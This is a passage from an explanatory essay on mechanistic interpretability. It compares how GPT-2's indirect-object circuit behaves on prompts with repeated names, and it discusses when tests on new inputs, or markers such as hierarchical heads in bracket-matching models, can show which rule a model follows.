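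Wang and colleagues used the account to look for a weakness. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names appear twice, for instance when a sentence about Mary's good day comes between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model gave the wrong name the higher probability on 23 per cent of such prompts, compared with 0.7 per cent normally. The figure was 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John instead, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

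Two years later, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used results on nearly the same prompts as evidence against the algorithm. If the model removed every repeated name, no name would be left and it could only guess. Instead, it favoured the right name by odds of about eight to one, and by more than three to one even with a third mention of Mary. The forecast that the model would get worse was correct, but the published algorithm implies that it should fail completely.

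The table shows how strongly the model and the circuit favour the right name. The numbers are natural log odds, so 0 is no better than guessing.

| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the new prompts, the original circuit answered correctly more often than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers run a circuit by itself, replacing all activity outside it with averages. The original circuit has connections that carry information about John's repetition but none that carry information about Mary's. Running it alone therefore removed the information that Mary's name was repeated too, and the circuit always suppressed "John". In the full model, some of the heads respond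 about equally to both repetitions. Scoring the circuit only on right answers would have made it seem to generalise very well, but Nainani and colleagues found the mistake by comparing it with the model.

When they added connections for the repetitions of Mary's name, which required no new heads, the circuit's performance fell to a little under four-fifths of the model's. The original study had found the right parts and was broadly right about what most of them do, but its three-step summary was too simple. It left out how the model chooses between two repeated names, because the original prompts never required that choice. Part of the answer seems to be an early head that favours whichever name came first.

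The circuit can also fail on prompts of the original kind. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched those prompts for the circuit's worst cases and found some where its output was very different from the full model's, including a cluster with romantic settings. These failures did not show up in the average score on familiar prompts.

### What new inputs can rule out

A model could score perfectly on the training strings by following the equal-count rule or the nesting rule, or even if it would switch to judging by the first bracket when the strings changed. Testing it on the new strings could distinguish these possibilities. A forecast on new inputs can rule out any explanation that is correct only on the cases the researcher has already examined, including one the researcher adjusted, knowingly or not, to fit those cases. But the rival explanations must give different predictions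 for the new inputs, so a million more strings of the training kind would not have distinguished the equal-count rule from the nesting rule.

Testing a model on new inputs can't show which of two methods it uses to follow the same rule, just as it couldn't distinguish the two XOR algorithms. For example, a model could check whether brackets are nested correctly by keeping a running total or by repeatedly deleting adjacent matching pairs and seeing whether anything remains, and both methods would give the same answer for every string.

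### When a marker is enough

A marker is enough for choosing among models from the same training process if developers have measured how often it is wrong and do not plan to alter the models. A developer with 200 bracket models who wants one that follows the nesting rule could sensibly start by testing those with hierarchical heads. If the marker is wrong about one of them, the developer has to test another.

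The marker is much less useful for ruling a behaviour out. About a third of the models that leaned towards nesting had no hierarchical head. If nesting were dangerous, a developer who approved every model without the marker would have approved those models too.

Anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to know the mechanism. An engineer who strengthened the sign-matching pattern to get more nesting would probably get less. Similarly, if developers start training models to show a marker, training might produce the marker without the rule it used to accompany. When a model has no similar models to compare it with, knowing its mechanism gives a reason to expect certain behaviour, while a marker carried over from other models gives very little. The account of the mechanism must still be right in the details that matter for the new input. Someone who knew all 26 heads in GPT-2's circuit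 but relied on the three-step summary would have forecast chance-level accuracy on inputs the model usually got right.
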